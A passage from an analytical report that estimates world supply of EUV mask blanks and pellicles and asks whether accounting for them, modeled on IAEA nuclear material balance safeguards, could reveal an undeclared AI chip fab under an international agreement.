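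Samsung's use makes the low end of the revenue estimate very hard to believe. A world total of 5,900 blanks in 2024 would have grown to about 7,400 by 2026 at the market growth rate QYResearch expects, or to 9,200 at 25 percent a year. Subtracting Samsung's use would leave only 1,900 to 3,700 blanks for TSMC, Intel, SK hynix and Micron together. Yet TSMC makes most of the world's leading-edge processors, so it probably uses more EUV blanks than Samsung.

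If Samsung accounts for between a fifth and a half of world use, the total is

5,500 ÷ 0.5 = 11,000 blanks

5,500 ÷ 0.2 = 27,500 blanks

A share of a little over a quarter gives about 20,000, a reasonable working figure for 2026. The share is a judgment, but two rough checks support the result. Adding 25 percent a year for seven years to the 2019 survey's 3,800 EUV blanks gives about 18,000. This may be a little low for the whole world, because the survey didn't include every mask maker, or a little high, because growth has not been that fast every year.

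The average price is the other check on the figure of 20,000 blanks. The newer QYResearch edition implies a market of about $770 million in 2026, which would put the average at $38,000 per blank. If the market is $1.3 billion, as AGC's target might suggest, the average is $65,000. Both prices are below the limit of $69,000 implied by Lee's mask price. A price of $100,000 is hard to reconcile with the QYResearch figure, because Samsung alone would then be spending $550 million, over 70 percent of that market.

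The world totals that follow from the mask surveys and from Samsung's use are:

| | Year | Best estimate | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chip mask blanks | to June 2020 | 595,000 | At least this many | Masks from ten makers, 94% yield |
| All chip mask blanks | 2026 | 930,000 | 690,000–1,230,000 | The 2020 figure, adjusted by judgment |
| EUV blanks | to June 2019 | 3,800 | At least this many | EUV masks from 11 makers, 74% yield |
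| EUV blanks | 2026 | 20,000 | 11,000–27,500 | Samsung's reported use, assumed share |

EUV blanks are therefore about 2 percent of all chip blanks. The ranges don't cover every possible error. For example, if the report about Samsung's use is wrong, the 2026 EUV estimate is wrong in proportion.

### Growth and new capacity

EUV blank shipments are growing quickly, and AI chips are part of the reason. HOYA's *Review of Operations* reports robust demand growth in the year to March 2026, as AI led customers to adopt finer processes and produce more chip designs. Sales of its chip mask blanks, EUV and optical together, grew 14 percent that year, according to HOYA's synopsis. In HOYA's second quarter of fiscal 2026, its EUV blank sales were more than 25 percent higher than a year earlier, according to Eastmoney.

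HOYA's experience also supports the finding that designs rather than wafers drive the use of blanks. HOYA told investors that shipments of chipmaking equipment rarely affect demand for blanks directly, and demand did not change when the outlook for equipment was poor in 2025. The company expects demand to keep growing as long as chipmakers continue research on smaller features.

Supply has been tight for some time. In November 2024, HOYA (2024) said it was struggling to keep up with demand and would add EUV production lines by March 2025. Eastmoney reports that Samsung asked for more blanks two years later, and that HOYA said it could not fully meet the request because other chipmakers' needs were rising too.

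A larger increase in capacity will come from an EUV blank plant that HOYA will build next to its existing site in Singapore, at an initial cost of about 42 billion yen. HOYA expects the plant to open in fiscal 2028, which begins in April 2028, so it will not add to supply in 2027. The company's finance chief, Ryo Hirooka, says in HOYA's *Highlights of FY2025* that the plant is meant to meet rising demand from existing customers. The Korean press reports suggest that one plant may not be enough even after it opens.

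In January 2024, AGC began an expansion that it expected to raise its EUV blank capacity by about 30 percent in 2025. A Japanese government program to strengthen supply chains supported the project. Neither HOYA nor AGC seems to publish its capacity in plates, so the percentage cannot be used to calculate a world total. The expansion suggests that AGC was planning for steadier growth than Samsung now expects.

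It is uncertain how fast the world total will rise. HOYA expects medium-term growth of more than 10 percent a year for EUV blanks. Starting from 20,000 in 2026, growth of 10 percent a year would give about 29,000 in 2030, while Samsung's 25 percent would give about 49,000. Shipments may stay closer to the lower path until the Singapore plant opens, because they are limited by how many blanks manufacturers can make.

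Shipments of optical blanks are growing too, though probably more slowly. Every new EUV design adds to demand for them, because most of its masks are optical. HOYA has received more inquiries from China for these blanks, but in December 2025 it was not yet sure whether the increase would last. One plausible explanation is that Chinese chipmakers without EUV scanners are using multi-patterning.

### Whether customs records could help

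Trade statistics, which governments collect independently of the suppliers, are hard to use as a check because the international tariff system has no six-digit code reserved for mask blanks. A customs officer might classify a blank with resist on it as an unexposed photographic plate, a category that includes many unrelated products, and one without resist as a glass article. Countries can add their own digits for more detail, but two countries may then divide the goods differently.

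A dedicated customs code would be more useful for EUV blanks than for optical ones because EUV production is more concentrated. Records from Japan and Singapore would cover nearly all exports today, and South Korea would join them if S&S Tech succeeds. Inspectors could estimate the number of blanks even if the records listed only weight, because a standard plate weighs roughly 325 grams. A shipment of 20,000 EUV blanks would weigh about 6.5 metric tons without packaging. Customs records would still miss blanks that stay in the country where they were made, such as those that AGC sells to a mask shop in Japan. Inspectors would need the suppliers' sales records to count these.

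## Pellicle demand and world pellicle output

The middle fab would need about 84 EUV pellicles a year if each one lasted 10,000 wafers, and about twice as many at the lifetimes that seem typical today. An EUV pellicle wears out as the scanner prints through it, so a fab that doubles its output also doubles its use of pellicles. Pellicle purchases could therefore help inspectors estimate a hidden fab's output, unlike blank purchases, which depend mainly on the number of designs. However, a fab can also print without pellicles, as Samsung did for years.

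### Why EUV pellicles wear out

Every material absorbs some light at 13.5 nm, so the membrane has to be extremely thin. Because an EUV mask is a mirror, the light crosses the pellicle twice, once on its way in and once on its way out. If the membrane transmits 90 percent of the light, only 81 percent (0.90 × 0.90) gets through both times, and the scanner takes longer to expose each wafer.

The absorbed light heats the membrane, which reaches 600 °C at a source power of 400 watts, ASML's Raymond Maas said in AnandTech's *EUV Pellicles Ready For Fabs, Expected to Boost Chip Yields and Sizes*. ASML's earlier polysilicon membranes couldn't withstand that temperature, so the company developed a composite membrane, described in ASML's *The EUV pellicle*.

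The newest pellicles are mats of carbon nanotubes. The mats have gaps but still stop particles, and they let more light through. Mitsui Chemicals (2024), a Japanese pellicle maker, reports that its version transmits at least 92 percent of the light. But EUV light turns the hydrogen in scanners into a plasma that eats away carbon. A coating protects the nanotubes but absorbs some of the light.

A small hidden fab could run its scanner at reduced power, since it has plenty of machine time. A silicon-based membrane would then stay cooler and probably last longer. Lower power might not help a nanotube membrane. According to the Japanese company Lintec, hydrogen plasma etches nanotubes fastest at about 300 to 400 °C and hardly at all above 900 °C (TrendForce, *Japan’s Adhesive Tape Firm Lintec Targets EUV Pellicles*, 2026).

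### The yearly requirement

The number of EUV pellicles a fab needs is

pellicles a year = EUV masks per set × wafers a year ÷ wafers per pellicle

with a minimum of one for each mask in use. The number of designs matters only through this minimum, since each wafer passes under just one mask set.

A lifetime of 10,000 wafers is a convenient starting point, but it is a development target. Mitsui Chemicals (2026) adopted it in April 2026 for a project with Japanese government support. The project aims for a pellicle that transmits at least 95 percent of the light and lasts for 10,000 wafers or more at a source power of 1,000 watts. At that lifetime, the three fabs would need:

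Small: 14 × 12,000 ÷ 10,000 = about 17 pellicles

Middle: 14 × 60,000 ÷ 10,000 = 84 pellicles

Large: 25 × 240,000 ÷ 10,000 = 600 pellicles

These are long-run averages. In its first year, the small fab would print 12,000 wafers with each of its 14 masks, so each mask would need a second pellicle that year. The fab would have to buy 28 pellicles, though the second set would last well into the next year.

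### How long today's pellicles last

Most reported lifetimes are shorter than Mitsui's target. The shortest come from tests published in 2025 by S&S Tech, which makes both pellicles and blanks. According to Chen, a metal silicide pellicle ruptured after five hours at 400 watts, and a specially coated nanotube pellicle lasted 13 hours in a scanner environment. At the 175 wafers an hour used earlier, those times would be equivalent to about 900 and 2,300 wafers. The true equivalents may be higher, because a test may keep the light on continuously, whereas a scanner's light is off while it moves between fields or wafers.

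Several other figures for pellicle lifetime are close to 5,000 wafers. *Multilayered EUV pellicle* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) says it is challenging for a pellicle to stay stable for 5,000 wafers with more than 90 percent transmission. In *CNT Pellicles Explained*, the investment blogger silentvalue cites a late-2025 paper linked to ASML for a nanotube pellicle lifetime of about 5,000 wafers. The blogger has invested in Canatu, a Finnish company that would benefit from high demand for pellicles, but the number fits the other evidence. *EUV Lithography Without Pellicles* (Chen, 2025) relays a report that TSMC's pellicles need replacing every three to four days. A busy scanner would print about 4,300 to 5,700 wafers in that time.

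TSMC said in 2024 that its own pellicles last four times as long as commercial ones and print 4.5 times as many wafers (Shilov 2024, *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success*). If commercial pellicles last for 5,000 wafers, TSMC's may last for more than 20,000. TSMC gave no absolute figures, however, and a hidden fab could not count on getting TSMC's pellicles.

### Which production lines are running

ASML made the first EUV pellicles itself, and told Frumusanu in 2021 that it had shipped thousands over two years. It licensed its technology to Mitsui, and Mitsui Chemicals (2021) announced the start of commercial production that May. Mitsui's production line makes silicon-based pellicles, and the company doesn't seem to have published the line's capacity.

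Mitsui's planned nanotube line is the only one with a firm output figure, 5,000 sheets a year. In 2024 the company expected to finish construction in December 2025, but called the date tentative. There seems to be no public confirmation that the line has begun commercial production.

Lintec, best known for adhesive tape, will invest about 7 billion yen to make around 10,000 nanotube pellicles a year and could begin mass production in 2026, according to a Nikkei report cited by TrendForce. As of May 2026, Lintec was still developing the production technology with a Japanese research institute.

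In South Korea, FST has equipment in place but has not yet shown that it can sell its full output. It holds a license from Canatu to mass-produce nanotube membranes on a Canatu reactor. The brokerage Yuanta Securities put FST's capacity at 5,000 to 6,000 pellicles a year, according to Asia Business Daily's *FST Expected to Expand EUV Segment Based on ArF Pellicle Dominance* (2026). Yuanta expected the line to add 200 to 300 billion won in yearly revenue once its yield stabilized. Dividing that revenue by the capacity gives 33 to 60 million won per pellicle, which is close to the reported prices, so Yuanta apparently assumed that FST would sell nearly everything it could make.

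S&S Tech has moved its pellicle equipment to its Yongin plant. Its *Investors Relations* (2026) lists a 400-watt metal-based pellicle as in pre-production and a 600-watt version as in development.

TSMC is also expanding its own production by converting an old factory in Hsinchu, Fab 3, to make EUV pellicles, according to Nenni's *TSMC Repurposing Old Fabs to Bring EUV Pellicle Production In-House*.

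| Maker | Membrane | Pellicles a year | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitsui, first line | Silicon-based | Not published | Commercial production since 2021 |
| Mitsui, second line | Nanotube | 5,000 planned | Construction due to end in December 2025 |
| Lintec | Nanotube | About 10,000 planned | Production possible from 2026 |
| FST | Nanotube | 5,000–6,000 | Equipment installed, yield not yet stable in April 2026 |
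| S&S Tech | Metal-based | Not published | Pre-production |
| TSMC | Not disclosed | Not published | In-house production, old fab under conversion |

### The three fabs against world output

If each pellicle lasts 10,000 wafers, the small, middle and large fabs would need about 0.3, 1.7 and 12 percent of the 5,000-sheet capacity of Mitsui's nanotube line. The table shows how many pellicles each fab would need at different pellicle lifetimes, with the share of Mitsui's capacity in brackets. In the last row, the small fab needs one pellicle per mask, which is the minimum.

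| Wafers per pellicle | Small fab | Middle fab | Large fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 73 (1.5%) | 365 (7.3%) | 2,609 (52%) |
| 5,000 | 34 (0.7%) | 168 (3.4%) | 1,200 (24%) |
| 10,000 | 17 (0.3%) | 84 (1.7%) | 600 (12%) |
| 20,000 | 14 (0.3%) | 42 (0.8%) | 300 (6%) |

If Mitsui, Lintec and FST all reached their planned or estimated capacity, they could make at least 20,000 nanotube pellicles a year, and the middle fab's 84 would be 0.4 percent of that. But capacity is a poor guide to what these companies ship now. A new line makes many rejects at first, and chipmakers test a pellicle at length before using it because a torn membrane could scatter debris inside a scanner worth well over $100 million. In its outlook for 2026, Canatu cautioned that the commercial rollout of nanotube pellicles depended on its customers' processes and timelines. The investment research firm Inderes expects volumes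 to become significant only in 2029 to 2030. If suppliers sell only 2,000 EUV pellicles to outside customers this year, the middle fab would need 4 percent of them, and a supplier would probably remember an unfamiliar customer who wanted 84.

Wafer counts also give an estimate of world pellicle use. Epoch AI's figures imply about 3.8 million wafers at 3 and 5 nm in 2025. With 14 to 25 EUV masks per design, that makes 53 to 95 million exposures, counting each wafer once for every mask. If fabs had used a pellicle on every mask, they would have needed 5,300 to 9,500 pellicles, excluding memory and assuming each pellicle lasts 10,000 wafers. The middle fab's 840,000 exposures would be 0.9 to 1.6 percent of the total. This share doesn't depend on how long pellicles last, as long as they last equally long everywhere. It would be higher if many declared fabs printed without pellicles, as they seem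 to.

### Printing without pellicles

An inspector cannot assume that an EUV fab buys pellicles. As of September 2025, Samsung had used EUV scanners for years without pellicles and had to clean or throw away masks that got dirty, according to a TheElec report reproduced in Chen's *Samsung does not use EUV pellicles* (2025). Samsung was then planning to use pellicles for certain core steps of its 2 nm process. In January 2026 it ordered pellicle handling equipment worth 25 billion won for its new fab in Taylor, Texas, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Accelerates Taylor Fab Ramp-Up* (2026).

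According to a 2023 TSMC paper that Chen cites, the company had only just completed its pellicle infrastructure and was not yet using it in production. This seems to conflict with Frumusanu's report of in-house pellicles at TSMC since 2019, but the two accounts may refer to different kinds of pellicle. TSMC writes in its annual report that in 2025 it was "developing and applying new mask pellicles and blanks", so it probably uses pellicles on at least some layers.

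Whether a fab needs pellicles depends on which chips it makes and which layer it is printing. Levinson said in Semiconductor Engineering's *High-NA EUV Complicates EUV Photomask Future* (2022) that memory makers can risk going without pellicles, but that logic chips benefit from them. On a contact mask, most of the surface is absorber, and a particle that lands there usually does no harm because that part of the mask is already dark.

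A fab without pellicles has to inspect printed wafers often enough to catch a dirty mask. Chen, drawing on work by ASML, suggests an inspection every 100 wafers or so. For the small fab, with 14 EUV layers and 12,000 wafers a year, this means 1,680 inspections a year, or about five a day. A particle arrives on average halfway between two inspections, so the share of dies lost is roughly

share lost = EUV masks × wafers between inspections ÷ (2 × wafers per particle × dies per mask)

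The losses below use Micron's assumption of one new particle per 20,000 wafers. They account for the possibility that two particles ruin the same die.

| Wafers between inspections | One 800 mm² die per mask | Two 400 mm² dies | Eight 100 mm² dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4% | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 16% | 4% |

Losses are highest for large dies, but even then a fab that inspects every 100 wafers loses only a few percent. At one particle per 10,000 wafers, the loss for the largest die would be about 7 percent. The estimate is pessimistic because it assumes that every particle is fatal. The fab can also reduce losses by inspecting the resist before etching, stripping it from affected wafers and printing the layer again. However, an inspection may miss a small defect, and a scanner as dirty as the early ones would cause far greater losses.

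Chen links the lack of pellicles to reported yields below 70 percent at EUV fabs. The link is plausible but hard to test, because the low yields he cites, at Samsung and Intel, came from new processes with many other possible causes of defects.

A hidden fab could easily decide that these losses were acceptable. The small fab would avoid buying about 17 pellicles a year but would probably want a spare set of EUV masks, which would take about 16 blanks at its 90 percent yield. It would need the spares only once, because each mask would need cleaning less than once a year. It would also expose wafers faster, because no membrane would absorb light. The price of pellicles would matter much less than the risk of discovery. At TrendForce's minimum estimate of 60 million won each, the middle fab's 84 pellicles would cost about $3.6 million a year, a trivial amount for a plant that makes 1.8 million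 AI dies.

An unexplained order for EUV pellicles would be strong evidence of an undeclared fab, because these pellicles have hardly any other use, but finding no such orders would be very weak evidence that no fab exists.

### Optical pellicles

Optical pellicles are cheap polymer films that last much longer than EUV pellicles, so a fab mostly needs one per mask. They typically sell for a few hundred thousand won, and the most expensive sell for about 1 million won ($700), according to TrendForce. The reference mask set would need 67 pellicles, and the middle fab, with four set-equivalents, would need 268.

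There seems to be no public count of world pellicle shipments, but FST's sales indicate the scale. Yuanta expected the company to earn 130 billion won from pellicles in 2026, before any large sales of nanotube ones. At 300,000 to 1 million won each, that would be 130,000 to 430,000 pellicles, or fewer if the revenue includes other products. The middle fab's 268 would be at most 0.2 percent of FST's output alone. A hidden fab without EUV scanners would need only these ordinary pellicles, about 460 a year for the middle case with the 115-mask process.

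## Whether the hidden fab's demand would stand out

World shipment totals would not reveal a hidden fab, even the large one that uses 1,367 blanks a year. Tracking every EUV blank by serial number could reveal the large and middle fabs, and perhaps the small one, but not a fab that works without EUV.

### Shares of world supply

The mask surveys imply that ten mask makers used about 595,000 blanks in the year to June 2020. The middle fab's 393 blanks would be 0.07 percent of that, and an even smaller share of the 2026 estimate.

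| | Small fab | Middle fab | Large fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All blanks used in a year** | 87 | 393 | 1,367 |
| Share of 595,000 (ten makers, to June 2020) | 0.015% | 0.07% | 0.23% |
| Share of 930,000 (estimate for 2026) | 0.009% | 0.04% | 0.15% |
| **EUV blanks used in a year** | 16 | 105 | 500 |
| Share of 5,900–19,700 (from revenue, 2024) | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.8% | 2.5–8.5% |
| Share of 11,000–27,500 (from Samsung's use, 2026) | 0.06–0.15% | 0.4–1.0% | 1.8–4.5% |

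A hidden fab's demand would stand out more in EUV blanks because the world makes so few of them. Using the working figure of 20,000 EUV blanks worldwide in 2026, the three fabs would take about 0.08, 0.5 and 2.5 percent. The 8.5 percent in the table depends on the lowest revenue estimate, which is hard to believe given Samsung's use of EUV blanks.

### Why world totals are too noisy

Blank use can change in a single year by much more than these shares. In the eBeam Initiative's 2018 survey, EUV mask deliveries more than doubled and total mask output rose 27 percent. A 27 percent increase on 595,000 blanks would be about 160,000 blanks, more than a hundred times what the large fab would use.

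Sales also vary. HOYA's blank sales rebounded 35 percent in fiscal 2024, excluding exchange-rate effects, after customers had run down their stocks. If HOYA now sells 14,000 of the world's 20,000 EUV blanks a year, 35 percent growth to that level would have added about 3,600 blanks. The large fab's 500 would be easy to miss in an increase of that size.

Growth is a problem for inspectors only if they can't predict it, and current forecasts differ widely. Starting from 20,000 blanks, HOYA's forecast of 10 percent annual growth and Samsung's of 25 percent differ by 3,000 blanks after one year. Even an excellent forecast, with a typical error of 5 percent, would be off by 1,000 blanks, twice the large fab's demand.

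Shipment totals include diverted blanks, so better forecasts would not reveal them. If a supplier unknowingly sells 105 EUV blanks to a front company, the total counts them as ordinary sales. If a declared mask shop buys them and passes them on, the total is the same as if the shop had used them itself. Inspectors can find the diverted blanks only by checking what each customer did with the blanks it received.

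A diversion of 105 blanks would stand out more against one mask shop's purchases than against world supply. It is half a percent of world supply, but 21 percent of the purchases of a shop that buys 500 EUV blanks a year.

### The accounts that nuclear inspectors keep

Nuclear inspectors have made such comparisons for decades. They call the method material balance accounting, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that checks civilian nuclear programs, defines it in its safeguards glossary, IAEA (2022). The operator of a plant divides it into areas and records everything that enters or leaves each one. At the end of a period, usually a year, the operator takes a physical inventory, which inspectors verify. For a mask shop, the equivalent calculation would be

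unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − masks shipped − scrap − closing stock

Suppose a shop starts the year with 300 EUV blanks and buys 2,000. It ships 1,750 masks, scraps 230 plates and finds 310 blanks in its storeroom at the end of the year. Ten plates are then unaccounted for.

The agency also compares each reported shipment with the receipt at the other end, a procedure it calls transit matching. For blanks, this would mean checking the makers' sales against the deliveries that mask shops report receiving. A sale to a front company would stand out because no declared shop would report receiving the blanks.

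The meaning of a gap depends on whether the material comes in pieces or in bulk. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* compares nuclear accounting with a bank's. A bank can know exactly how much money it holds because each banknote has its value printed on it, but plant operators can only estimate the contents of a drum of uranium oxide by measurement. According to the IAEA glossary, operators should therefore expect some discrepancy at a plant that handles loose material, but none at a plant that handles only countable items. A discrepancy in countable items means that somebody has made a mistake or taken something.

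Mask blanks, like banknotes, can be counted rather than measured, so in principle the gap should be zero. In practice, the balance error would come almost entirely from mistakes, such as unrecorded breakages or a box that two companies each think the other has. The agency's error estimates for nuclear material cover only measurement error, not mistakes, so they are of limited help in predicting how accurate a blank account would be.

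### The smallest diversion an account can detect

Inspectors have to decide how large a gap should trigger an alarm. With a lower threshold, they will catch more real diversions but also accuse more honest companies.

Let s be the balance error (a standard deviation), and assume that the gap follows a bell curve centered on zero when nobody has diverted anything. An honest system exceeds 1.645 × s only 5 percent of the time, so an alarm set there has a false alarm rate of 5 percent. A diversion of B blanks moves the whole curve up by B. For 95 percent of the curve to lie above the alarm level, its center has to be another 1.645 × s higher:

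B ≥ 1.645 × s + 1.645 × s = 3.29 × s

The agency once used this formula to estimate the smallest loss that accounting could be expected to detect, according to Lyman (2005) in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* For a plant with a measurement error of 1 percent, that loss is 3.29 percent of everything the plant processes between inventories. In 1990, Marvin Miller of MIT applied the formula to a large Japanese plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel and got 246 kg of plutonium a year, more than 30 times the 8 kg that the agency treats as enough for a bomb. Lyman writes that the agency seems to have stopped using the standard by 1991, perhaps partly because the results were embarrassing.

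Dividing each fab's demand for EUV blanks by 3.29 gives the largest balance error at which inspectors could still detect it:

| | Small fab | Middle fab | Large fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV blanks diverted in a year | 16 | 105 | 500 |
| Largest balance error allowed | 5 | 32 | 152 |
| As a share of 10,000 blanks a year | 0.05% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| As a share of 20,000 blanks a year | 0.02% | 0.16% | 0.8% |

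A flow of 10,000 blanks is near the low end of the range for world shipments in 2026, and 20,000 is the best estimate. To detect the middle fab in a flow of 20,000, an account of blanks would need an error slightly below 0.2 percent. The IAEA glossary gives expected errors of 0.2 percent for uranium enrichment plants, 0.3 percent for uranium fuel fabrication and 1 percent for plutonium reprocessing. The required accuracy would be demanding for powders and liquids, but it is modest for items that people can count.

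The 95 and 5 percent figures are conventions. An advisory group proposed the agency's original detection goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The agency's 2001 glossary (IAEA) gave the usual false alarm rate as 5 percent or less and described a 90 percent detection probability as "high". With 1 percent false alarms and 90 percent detection, the multiplier rises from 3.29 to 3.61, and the allowed error for the middle fab falls from 32 blanks to 29. A 50 percent chance of exposure might still deter a government with a lot to lose. If inspectors accepted that chance, with 5 percent false alarms, the multiplier would be only 1.645 and the allowed error would be 64 blanks.

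Inspectors can also add up several years. If the errors in different years are independent, the total error grows only with the square root of the number of years, while a steady diversion grows in proportion to it. The number of years needed is then

years = (3.29 × s ÷ B)²

The middle fab's demand would take about three years to stand out if the balance error were 50 blanks, and about ten years if it were 100. Waiting would not help detect the small fab, which buys its 16 EUV blanks once and may never need more.

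### How accurate a count of plates could be

Nobody seems to have tried to keep such an account for mask blanks, so we can only estimate its accuracy. Suppose the world ships 20,000 EUV blanks a year, and for 1 percent of them the records are off by one blank in either direction. If these 200 mistakes are independent, they mostly cancel, and the balance error is the square root of 200, or about 14 blanks. Inspectors could then detect a diversion of 47 blanks, less than half of what the middle fab needs but three times what the small one needs.

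But mistakes often affect several plates at once. If clerks misplace whole boxes of five, there are fewer mistakes but each is larger, and the balance error rises to about 32. The middle fab would then be at the limit of detection.

Mistakes that all go in the same direction are worse because they don't cancel. If technicians throw away 1 percent of the plates without recording them as scrap, 200 plates will seem to be missing every year. Inspectors could subtract a constant loss once they knew about it, but if the loss varied between zero and 2 percent from year to year, they couldn't distinguish the middle fab's 105 plates from that variation.

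Serial numbers largely solve this problem. If ten plates are missing, inspectors know which ten, who last had them and when, whereas a plain count would give them only the number missing. They can then ask the mask shop to find those plates or explain what happened to them. An honest shop can usually find a mislaid box or correct a wrong entry, but a shop that has diverted plates has to show them to the inspectors or invent a story.

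Investigating discrepancies can make detection much easier. Suppose the account contains 200 honest discrepancies a year and investigators resolve 95 percent of them. About ten remain, with a standard deviation of about three, so even the small fab's 16 missing plates would stand out at five standard deviations. If investigators could resolve only 80 percent, about 40 would remain, with a standard deviation of a little over six. The 16 plates would then amount to only two and a half standard deviations, too few to meet the detection rule. The small fab is therefore detectable only if inspectors have the staff and authority to investigate nearly every discrepancy, and if its owner cannot supply a convincing false explanation, such as a record of scrapping the plates.

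Inspectors would also have to check that the plates listed in a storeroom were really there. They would not need to handle all of them. The IAEA glossary gives an approximate formula for the number of items to check:

sample = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of items listed, D the number missing and β the accepted chance that the sample includes none of the missing ones. For a storeroom that lists 2,000 blanks, of which 105 are gone, checking 57 at random gives a 95 percent chance of discovering at least one absence. If only 16 are gone, the sample has to be 342. Checking a plate's identity is quick compared with measuring nuclear material. *Nuclear Engineering International*'s site, NEI Magazine, puts the uncertainty of on-site radiation measurements at 1 to 10 percent, and inspectors who want better than that have to send samples to a laboratory.

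Tracking is more practical because few companies make EUV blanks or masks. Twenty thousand plates a year is about 80 per working day, which a small office could track. The number of suppliers may grow, since HOYA says its customers may gradually start buying from several sources. A third or fourth supplier would add some work but would not change the method.

### What makers already record

Blank makers and mask shops probably already track EUV blanks individually, because to hide a blank's flaws under the absorber, a shop needs a map of the flaws that it can match to that blank. This is an inference from how the shops work, as there seems to be no public description of how HOYA or AGC number their blanks or how long they keep the records.

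The flaw map could also serve as a fingerprint for each plate. The pits and bumps under the mirror are in random positions, and nobody can move them without destroying the plate. If a shop put a diverted plate's serial number on a cheaper or rejected one, an inspector with the original map could discover the switch. The inspector would need access to a suitable inspection machine, so this check would be for suspicious cases, not every plate. It wouldn't work on a blank with no flaws, but suppliers had still not eliminated flaws when they last gave public figures.

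Records are useful only if nobody has altered them. The blogger nacicankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, proposes an easy way to protect records of chip serial numbers, which would work equally well for blanks. The manufacturer computes a hash of its records, a short string of characters that changes if any entry is edited, and publishes only the hash. Outsiders learn nothing about the records, but inspectors who later obtain them can check that the company has not edited them since. Publishing a hash now would be especially valuable because no dispute yet gives a company or government a reason to falsify the data.

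A hash cannot show that the records were complete. If a maker leaves 105 plates out of its list, the hash will still match the incomplete list. nacicankaya considers that threat contrived for chips that TSMC has already made. It is more plausible for blanks made after an agreement, when a government might pressure a supplier to omit some. Inspectors could check for omissions by comparing the list with the maker's glass purchases or the logs of its coating machines.

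### What commercial secrecy would allow

Companies have reasons to keep these numbers private. Blank use depends mainly on designs and development work, so competitors who saw a chipmaker's orders could tell how many designs it was preparing and perhaps how much trouble it was having with a new process.

However, an inspectorate would not have to publish anything, and it could work without seeing a mask shop's most valuable secret, the pattern on the mask. Nuclear inspections provide a precedent. IAEA rules let a government request a special accounting area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information. Inspectors then measure what goes in and what comes out without watching the step itself. At a mask shop, inspectors could similarly read the serial numbers of the blanks at the entrance and of the finished masks and scrap at the exit.

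This arrangement would not catch a declared mask shop that secretly makes a set of masks for the hidden fab and ships it under a legitimate customer's name, because the serial numbers would still balance at the shop's exit. Inspectors would have to follow the masks to the declared fab and check that they arrived and stayed there. This is probably the most intrusive part of the scheme, because it extends the accounting from a handful of mask shops to every fab with an EUV scanner, where masks are in constant use and managers are reluctant to interrupt production.

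### How quickly the account would work

Nuclear inspectors set their deadlines by how long a cheater would need to turn stolen material into a weapon. For pure plutonium metal, the IAEA glossary puts this at seven to ten days. By comparison, the first chips would appear about five months after mask blanks disappear, even if everything else were ready. A mask shop needs several weeks to make a full set of masks, and a 5 nm wafer then spends about three and a half months in the fab.

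An annual balance could still be too slow. If the small fab's owner took the plates just after one inventory, the fab could produce chips for seven months before the next. At 30,000 AI dies a month, it would make about 210,000, enough for two of the largest data centers that Koopmanschap and Barten think an owner might conceal. A balance every three months would close before the first wafer was finished. With so few plates, quarterly or even monthly accounts should be manageable.

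After the books are closed, any discrepancy still has to be noticed and resolved, and the nuclear industry's record on this is discouraging. Lyman describes a Japanese fuel plant at Tokai where about 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for by 1994, apparently because powder was sticking to the equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency wanted the operator to cut open the sealed workstations and recover the powder. The operator refused until the discrepancy became public, then took more than two years and spent $100 million to reduce it to below 10 kg. In Britain, a pipe at the Thorp reprocessing plant leaked 190 kg of dissolved plutonium over about nine months. The accounting department was the first to notice, but it took eight months to do so.

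Glass plates don't stick to pipes or leak, so the physical causes of these delays would not apply to blanks, but the political causes would. Lyman thinks the agency is reluctant to treat an unexplained loss as a violation, and a body that monitored chipmaking would face the same temptation to wait. However, an operator can argue for years about the uncertainty in a plutonium measurement, and would find it harder to explain the disappearance of 105 plates with known serial numbers that may have cost $38,000 to $65,000 each.

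### Scanners, staff and buildings

Inspectors might not need to account for mask blanks to find a hidden fab. Such a fab also requires scanners, specialists and a large building, and any of these could reveal it before its operators bought any blanks.

Tracking scanners is the strongest alternative to tracking mask blanks. The small and middle fabs would need only one or two EUV scanners, but ASML is the only maker, and a machine the size of a bus is too big to misplace. Inspectors would notice a missing scanner more easily than a half-percent shortfall in blanks.

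The people a hidden fab needs may be nearly as good a clue. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of experts have the skills to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication, and that building an advanced chip industry without them would be very difficult. They propose checking that these people are not working on covert projects. They also think whistleblower programs, backed by international rules, may be enough to expose a secret chip supply chain. They rate personnel tracking and general intelligence gathering as highly feasible within a year, and tracking materials and parts as moderately feasible in one to three years. These ratings are judgments of how soon a measure could start, not of how likely it is to catch a cheater.

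Satellites could spot a fab under construction, but Scher and Thiergart warn that images may not distinguish even a data center from other industrial buildings. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* shows that outsiders can learn a lot about Chinese fabs, but not everything. It estimates that Huawei's network of fabs will spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment. It also describes two neighboring fab buildings joined by a bridge for carrying wafers. The United States restricts exports to one, which works on advanced chips, while the other can import equipment because it officially runs only older processes. The analysts could only suspect what crossed the bridge.

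All three clues appear earlier than missing blanks, because construction takes years and the scanners and most of the staff have to be in place before masks are useful. If inspectors could monitor only one thing, it should be EUV scanners.

Tracking mask blanks would help most when other clues fail to reveal a scanner. Its owner might have hidden it before the agreement began, or falsely reported it as broken and stripped for parts. Each new chip design takes more blanks, so tracking them would give inspectors another chance to find the machine.

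Part of a declared fab could also make AI chips in secret. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) treats this separately from the problem of an undeclared fab and describes two ways it could happen. The owner may understate the output of declared machines or install undeclared machines in a secret room. To detect understated output, the paper suggests monitoring the fab's purchases for undeclared chipmaking materials, which is the closest any of these proposals comes to counting blanks. To detect hidden machines, it suggests checking the building against its design. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes that inspectors visit fabs to determine how many chips they make and of what kind.

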